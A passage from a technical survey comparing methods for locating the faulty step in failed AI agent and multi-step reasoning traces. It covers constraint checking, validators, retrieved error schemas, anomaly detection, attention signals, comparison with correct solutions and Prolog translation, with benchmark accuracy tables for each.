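In the pens example, a program could first look for words that a step shares with a prompt component. It would find "round" in both the rule and step 2, and pass this pair to the model as a possible cause of the error. Another check could compare the numbers and report that £4.20 in step 1 has become £4 in step 2. The model would then judge whether the rule required the rounding, and whether rounding makes sense when a customer needs exact change.

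The rule would still be only a suspected cause until a rerun test confirmed it. Text matching is also fragile. The program would find no match if step 2 said "call it £4", and it would find an irrelevant match if the prompt asked the solver to "round off the reply with a greeting".

### Rules first, model second

In AgentRx, Barke and colleagues use GPT-5 to write the rules, called constraints. It writes some once, from the tool descriptions and any written policy, and others at each step, from what has happened so far. Each constraint has a condition that determines when it applies and a statement that must then be true. In one run, an agent looked up a product and reported that 11 T-shirt options were available. The agent's call to the product tool triggered a constraint that counted the options in the tool's data, and the count did not match the agent's.

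A program checks the constraints on structured data, and a model checks those that need interpretation. Each violation goes into a log with its step number and the evidence. GPT-5 then reads the trace and the log and identifies the first error that the agent never recovered from. It can disregard logged violations that seem mistaken in context.

The table shows exact-step accuracy as the researchers added the violation log and their checklist of failure categories. In this version, the model wrote new constraints at every step.

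| Traces | Judge alone | With violations | With checklist | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, online shop (39) | 29.9% | 42.7% | 30.8% | 39.3% |
| Flash, cloud incidents (42) | 80.2% | 81.7% | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Magentic-One, web and files (44) | 32.6% | 34.1% | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| Mixed set from earlier benchmarks (45) | 51.9% | 61.5% | 55.6% | 61.5% |

The violation log clearly improved diagnosis on two of the four sets, but only by about five correct diagnoses on τ-bench and four on the mixed set. On the long Magentic-One traces, exact accuracy hardly changed, but the judge's average distance from the labelled step fell from 22.5 steps to 14.9. The experiment doesn't show how much the exact checks contributed, because the log combines violations found by a program with violations found by a model.

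The log can also mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned its work around the file. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked a request. The judge focused on this real but later problem and blamed the filter.

Some failures may break no rule. In a third of the τ-bench runs, the agent failed because the user's request lacked necessary information. The judge never identified this category correctly, whether or not it was given the violations. Barke and colleagues don't explain why, but constraints can check little when information is missing.

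A model can also copy a bad instruction into the constraints it writes. Given the pens prompt, it might write "every intermediate result is a whole number". The program would then flag step 1, where £4.20 is correct, and pass step 2. This risk is greater in self-diagnosis, because the model writing the constraints has already accepted the instruction once.

The extra evidence also raises the cost. Even a cheaper version, which writes all the constraints in one go, costs 18 cents per trace, compared with 5 cents for the judge alone. Writing the constraints accounts for about 81% of the 18 cents.

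### Fixed checks on prompts and outputs

*AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed set of 15 validators to examine each model call in an agent system. Most of the validators are language models, each given a narrow question. The paper lists four rule-based validators, although its introduction gives the number as three. These four check for strange characters, excessive repetition, invalid Python code, and facts that changed between the input and the output. The last check uses text patterns and approximate matching, so it might catch £4.20 changing to £4.

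Four of the model-based validators check the prompt itself for contradictory instructions, worked examples that don't fit the instructions, unusual cases that the prompt doesn't cover, and gaps in the range of examples. If the worked example in the pens prompt kept the pence, the validator that compares examples with instructions could detect the conflict with the rounding rule. It would find nothing if the example also rounded, because the prompt would then be consistent.

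Two further tools look for root causes. The first, a model, reads the raw outputs of the calls. In a 200-megabyte log, it found that two agents had failed to total a shopping cart because they lacked the necessary tools. The second reads the results of nine validators, grouped by type and severity, and found that inputs used the field name "applications" where the prompt required "available_apps".

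Mulian and colleagues tested the validators on IBM's agent system CUGA, which attempted 24 tasks with each of three models. They report detection rates of 64–88%, yet GPT-4o solved 14 of the 24 tasks. They acknowledge that many of the detected issues were harmless, so a flag from these validators does little to explain why a run failed.

The researchers inspected diagnoses for 26 pairs of runs, each with a failed and a successful run of the same task. Comparing the two runs gave a better explanation than the failed run alone in 12 cases and a similar one in the other 14. For one question about a T-shirt order, the diagnosis from the failed run alone was only that a planning agent had produced no output. The comparison showed that the agent had looked for product reviews instead of replies to the user's question.

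The researchers then revised CUGA's prompts, for example by correcting worked examples that contradicted the instructions. On 204 web tasks, the share that GPT-4o solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 47% to 52%. The share rose from 38% to 46% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 35% to 42% for Mistral Medium. But people chose and wrote these revisions, and the researchers did not compare them with revisions made without the validators. They also did not remove the rule-based checks to see what those checks added.

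### Patterns from earlier failures

Systems that handle similar tasks with the same agents and tools tend to fail in similar ways. *CORRECT* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this to help a model diagnose new failures. A model first summarises each past failure, or each group of similar failures, in an error schema that lists the signs of the error, the conditions that led to it and advice for recognising it. When a new run fails, a program converts its trace into a list of numbers, finds the schemas with the most similar numbers, and adds those schemas to the diagnosing model's prompt.

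On the Who&When traces, schemas raised GPT-5's exact-step accuracy from 18.3% to 38.1% on the algorithm-generated runs and from 8.6% to 17.2% on the hand-crafted ones. The effect varied by model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse with schemas on the algorithm-generated runs. Complete past traces were less useful than short schemas. On the hand-crafted runs, they raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 3.5% to 5.2%, while schemas raised it to 12.1%. On the algorithm-generated runs, complete traces lowered its accuracy.

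To test how much the matching contributed, Yu and colleagues replaced all five retrieved schemas with irrelevant ones. GPT-5's accuracy on the hand-crafted runs fell from 17.2% (10 of 58) to 12.1% (7 of 58), but it was still higher than the 8.6% (5 of 58) it scored without schemas. The pattern was the same for Qwen2.5-7B. About 40% of GPT-5's gain remained when the schemas described the wrong errors, perhaps because any example of a careful diagnosis helps a model look for the right kind of step.

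The researchers also restarted failed runs from the steps that CORRECT had identified. The agents then succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 10% when they restarted from random steps. This suggests that the identified steps are worth revisiting even when they don't exactly match the labels.

CORRECT's obvious weak point is new kinds of error, since its store has no schemas for them. It can add schemas as it runs, but only after a user confirms that a diagnosis was right. If the model misses an unfamiliar error, CORRECT adds no schema for it. CORRECT also searches by overall similarity, so it may retrieve a failure on a similar topic that had a different cause. Yu and colleagues say it is unclear whether similarity is the best way to search.

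### Steps that look unusual

Other methods look for steps that differ from those in a normal run, so they need no examples of past failures. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) introduced DuoTrace, which selects suspicious steps before a model reads the trace. (This is not the Zhang group that built Who&When.) Its detector is a neural network that compresses a description of each step into a few numbers, then tries to reconstruct the description from them. Because the detector is trained only on successful runs, it should reconstruct ordinary steps well and unusual ones badly.

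The program standardises the reconstruction errors within each trace to get a score Z for every step. It then raises the score of any step that looks more unusual than its parent, the step that called it:

R(step) = Z(step) + α · max(0, Z(step) − Z(parent))

The constant α sets how much a sudden change matters. DuoTrace passes the diagnosing model the 20% of steps with the highest R, along with the steps directly before and after them in the chain of calls.

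The next table gives exact-step accuracy on Who&When. ECHO is another method that structures the model's reading of a trace. ECHO and CORRECT both used Qwen3.5-plus here.

| Diagnosing model or method | Algorithm-generated, alone | Algorithm-generated, with DuoTrace | Hand-crafted, alone | Hand-crafted, with DuoTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.4% | 35.7% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.9% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 24.1% |
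| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 33.3% | 12.1% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 38.1% | 46.0% | 17.2% | 25.9% |
| ECHO | 42.1% | 48.4% | 22.4% | 25.9% |
| CORRECT | 51.6% | 58.7% | 20.7% | 31.0% |

Over all 184 runs, CORRECT with DuoTrace named the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the exact step in 50.0%, which is 8.1 points higher for the step than CORRECT alone. Zhang and colleagues also tried selecting the same number of steps at random, from the start of the trace, or by searching for words such as "error" and "failed". DuoTrace did better than all three, so its benefit doesn't come only from shortening the trace.

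The algorithm-generated traces have at most ten steps, so the top 20% should be only one or two of them, and the paper reports that this selection included the labelled step in 98.4% of cases. Picking one of the selected steps at random should then be right at least 49% of the time, which is better than five of the six methods did with DuoTrace's help. The paper doesn't discuss this discrepancy, but either the neighbouring steps made the models less accurate or the detector divides the traces into more steps than the benchmark does.

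On the hand-crafted traces, the selection included the labelled step in 91.4% of cases. This fell to 60.3% when the researchers removed the detector's information about the text's meaning, and to 70.7% when they instead removed information about which step called which.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual step can be correct and that an error can look normal. The second problem is more serious for a filter, because the diagnosing model never receives the steps that the filter removes. For example, if the successful runs often contained harmless rounding, DuoTrace might drop the step with the harmful rounding.

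### Surprise and attention inside a small model

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MASPrism*, have a small model read the trace without writing anything. As Qwen3-0.6B reads, it assigns a probability to each token given the text before it. MASPrism averages the model's surprise over the tokens in a step:

N = −(1 / number of tokens) × Σ log P(token | earlier text)

A high N often marks a step where the failure becomes visible, such as an error message, but the mistake that caused it may have looked ordinary. MASPrism therefore also measures attention, which indicates how much the model draws on each earlier step as it reads the surprising steps.

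The model reads the trace twice. For the first reading, the program shortens every step so that the whole trace fits. It then selects the most surprising steps as symptoms, moving up any that contain words such as "error", and picks the five earlier steps that receive the most attention from them. Before the second reading, it restores the full text of the symptoms and the candidates. It scores each earlier step k against each symptom m:

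score = (attention from m to k / average attention from m) × (1 + max(0, N_m − N_k))

The second factor favours an unremarkable step that leads to a surprising one. The program adds up each step's scores across all the symptoms and gives a bonus to steps that several symptoms point to.

MASPrism identified the exact faulty step in 27.6% of the hand-crafted Who&When runs and 36.5% of the algorithm-generated ones. The first figure is close to what some much larger 2026 models achieved by prompting, although those results cover fewer runs. MASPrism took 2.66 seconds per hand-crafted trace, and its rankings did not change when the researchers repeated the analysis.

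Much of the result comes from attention. When Liu and colleagues ranked steps by surprise alone, the labelled step was among the top five in 26.7% of the hand-crafted runs and 53.6% of the algorithm-generated ones. The algorithm-generated runs have fewer than nine steps on average, so picking five steps at random would do about as well. Ranking by attention raised the figures to 64.7% and 96.4%. The second reading also mattered on long traces. Without it, the method identified the exact step in only 5.2% of the hand-crafted runs.

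The researchers say these signals can guide where to look first but do not establish a cause. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities and attention, though the small model that does the reading need not be the one that solved the problem.

### Steps missing from correct solutions

When a problem has a definite answer, correct solutions to the same problem offer a more specific standard of comparison. A different Liu group uses them in Stepwise Confidence Attribution. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, have the solver attempt each problem 20 times and separate the attempts with correct answers from the rest. In the simpler version of the method, a step's confidence is

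average over the correct attempts of [highest similarity between this step and any step in the attempt]

A step that doesn't resemble anything in the correct attempts gets a low score. The more elaborate version represents each solution as a graph of intermediate results and the operations that connect them. It finds the parts a solution shares with correct ones, then trains a small network to predict which steps belong to those parts. The trained network can score a new solution without an answer key.

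The researchers compared both versions with a baseline in which they asked the solver whether each step was true and used the probability it gave as the step's score. The table shows how well each method ranked right steps above wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is what random scores would give.

| Problems | Solver | Solver's own judgement | Similarity | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
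| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | Phi-4-reasoning | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| MATH | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| MATH | Phi-4-reasoning | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The solvers' own judgements were close to useless, but comparison with correct solutions helped a good deal on the school problems. It helped less on the harder MATH problems, perhaps because they can be solved in more ways. The similarity scores also had an advantage over the solvers because they relied on the answer key to identify the correct attempts.

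The graph method scored highest when its comparison set contained only correct attempts. On questions that take several facts to answer, it scored 0.81 for the DeepSeek model with correct attempts only, 0.78 with attempts that gave the most common answer, right or wrong, and 0.65 with all attempts. For Llama, whose most common answer was often wrong, the three scores were 0.65, 0.57 and 0.52.

A valid but unusual step can still look wrong. According to the paper, such a step can score highly if it appears in at least one correct attempt, but the similarity formula averages over all the correct attempts. If there were ten, a step with a similarity of 0.9 to two of them and 0.2 to the other eight would score only 0.34.

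In the pens example, step 2 would stand out because correct attempts would not round. But if the rule made the solver round every time, there would be no correct attempts to compare with. Using the most common answer as the standard instead would be worse, because that answer would be £6 and step 2 would get a high score.

Liu and colleagues also gave solvers the confidence scores for their failed attempts and asked them to try again. This improved the rate of successful corrections by up to 13.5% over telling them only that the answer was wrong. The solvers with scores also saw their earlier reasoning, which may explain some of the benefit. A fairer comparison would give the other solvers their earlier reasoning too, with random scores.

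### Translating the reasoning into logic

When formal checks are used, the model runs before the checker. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses gpt-oss-120B to translate each reasoning step into Prolog, a programming language for logic. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements, then checks the step.

For step i, let P be the premises established so far, C the constraints and φ the step's claim. The program first checks that the premises and constraints don't contradict each other. It then checks whether the claim follows from what came before by looking for a case in which the earlier statements are true and the claim is false:

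P(i − 1) ∧ C(i − 1) ∧ ¬φ(i)

Here ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". If no such case exists, the claim follows. Any such case is a counterexample, which anyone can inspect without trusting the model's opinion of the step.

A check may fail because a good step was translated badly. SymDiag therefore translates everything twice. One translation follows the text directly, and the other first restates each step more strictly to bring out hidden assumptions. Its Self-Auditor compares the facts, constraints and claims in the two versions and reports a translation error if they differ greatly. It also reports one if the apparent failure disappears after a small change that the text allows, such as renaming a variable. Only translations that pass this audit go on to the step-by-step check.

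Cui and colleagues tested SymDiag on 240 traces from eight datasets, using traces that people had checked for sound reasoning. It reached an F1 of 70.7 at judging whether a trace was sound. On every dataset, it outperformed the alternatives, including a group of judges that used the same gpt-oss-120B model. When the researchers removed one part at a time, F1 fell most without the solver's checks on each step and next most without the Self-Auditor, so the formal part adds something that the model alone does not. These scores are for verdicts on whole traces and don't measure how often SymDiag located the right step.

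Before any auditing, 46.6% of cases failed somewhere in the process, including 20.1% with translation errors. Several rounds of feedback from the Self-Auditor reduced translation errors to almost zero and raised the pass rate from 53.4% to 81.4%. However, these translation errors are mistakes in Prolog syntax, and a translation can be valid Prolog but still misrepresent the step. Comparing two translations will catch some of these cases, but the same model writes both, so it may misread the step the same way twice.

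The pens trace could cause this kind of trouble. If one translation includes the rounding rule as a constraint and the other omits it, step 2 will be valid under one and invalid under the other. The Self-Auditor might then report a translation error even though the problem is in the prompt. If both include the rule, SymDiag finds no fault, just like a premise checker that has been given the rule.

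Running a logic solver once with the rule and once without it could still be useful here. It would show that £6 follows only when the rule is among the premises. This would prove that the written argument depends on the rule, but not that the language model would stop rounding if the rule were removed.

### When the program and the model disagree

None of these systems has a program and a model diagnose a trace independently and then uses a fixed rule to settle their disagreements. AgentRx comes closest to having such a rule, since its judge can overrule the reported violations, but the judge reads them first, so its diagnosis isn't independent. SymDiag has a rule for its two translations, which counts a trace as sound if every step passes in at least one approved version.

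An invented example shows what such a rule has to balance. Suppose a model has a recall and a specificity of 70% each. A program that checks arithmetic catches only 30% of wrong solutions, because most errors are of other kinds, but it wrongly flags just 1% of correct ones. If their mistakes are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 70% | 70% |
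| Program alone | 30% | 99% |
| Flag if either does | 79% | 69.3% |
| Flag only if both do | 21% | 99.7% |

Neither way of combining the program and the model is clearly best, so it makes more sense to treat their flags differently. Among 1,000 solutions of which 100 are wrong, the program flags 39, and 30 of those are wrong. The model flags another 316 that the program passed, but only 49 of those, or 16%, are wrong. A developer could act on the program's flags at once and check the model's additional flags with rerun tests or a human reader. A pass from the program is weak evidence that a solution is correct, since the program passes 70% of the wrong ones.

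These figures are too high if a model writes the program's rules, because the program and the model may then make the same mistakes. A simple arithmetic check avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how a model interprets the prompt.

Disagreement between checks is sometimes useful for diagnosis. In the pens trace, an arithmetic check flags step 2, but a check against the prompt passes it. Both checks are right, and comparing their results points to the rule.
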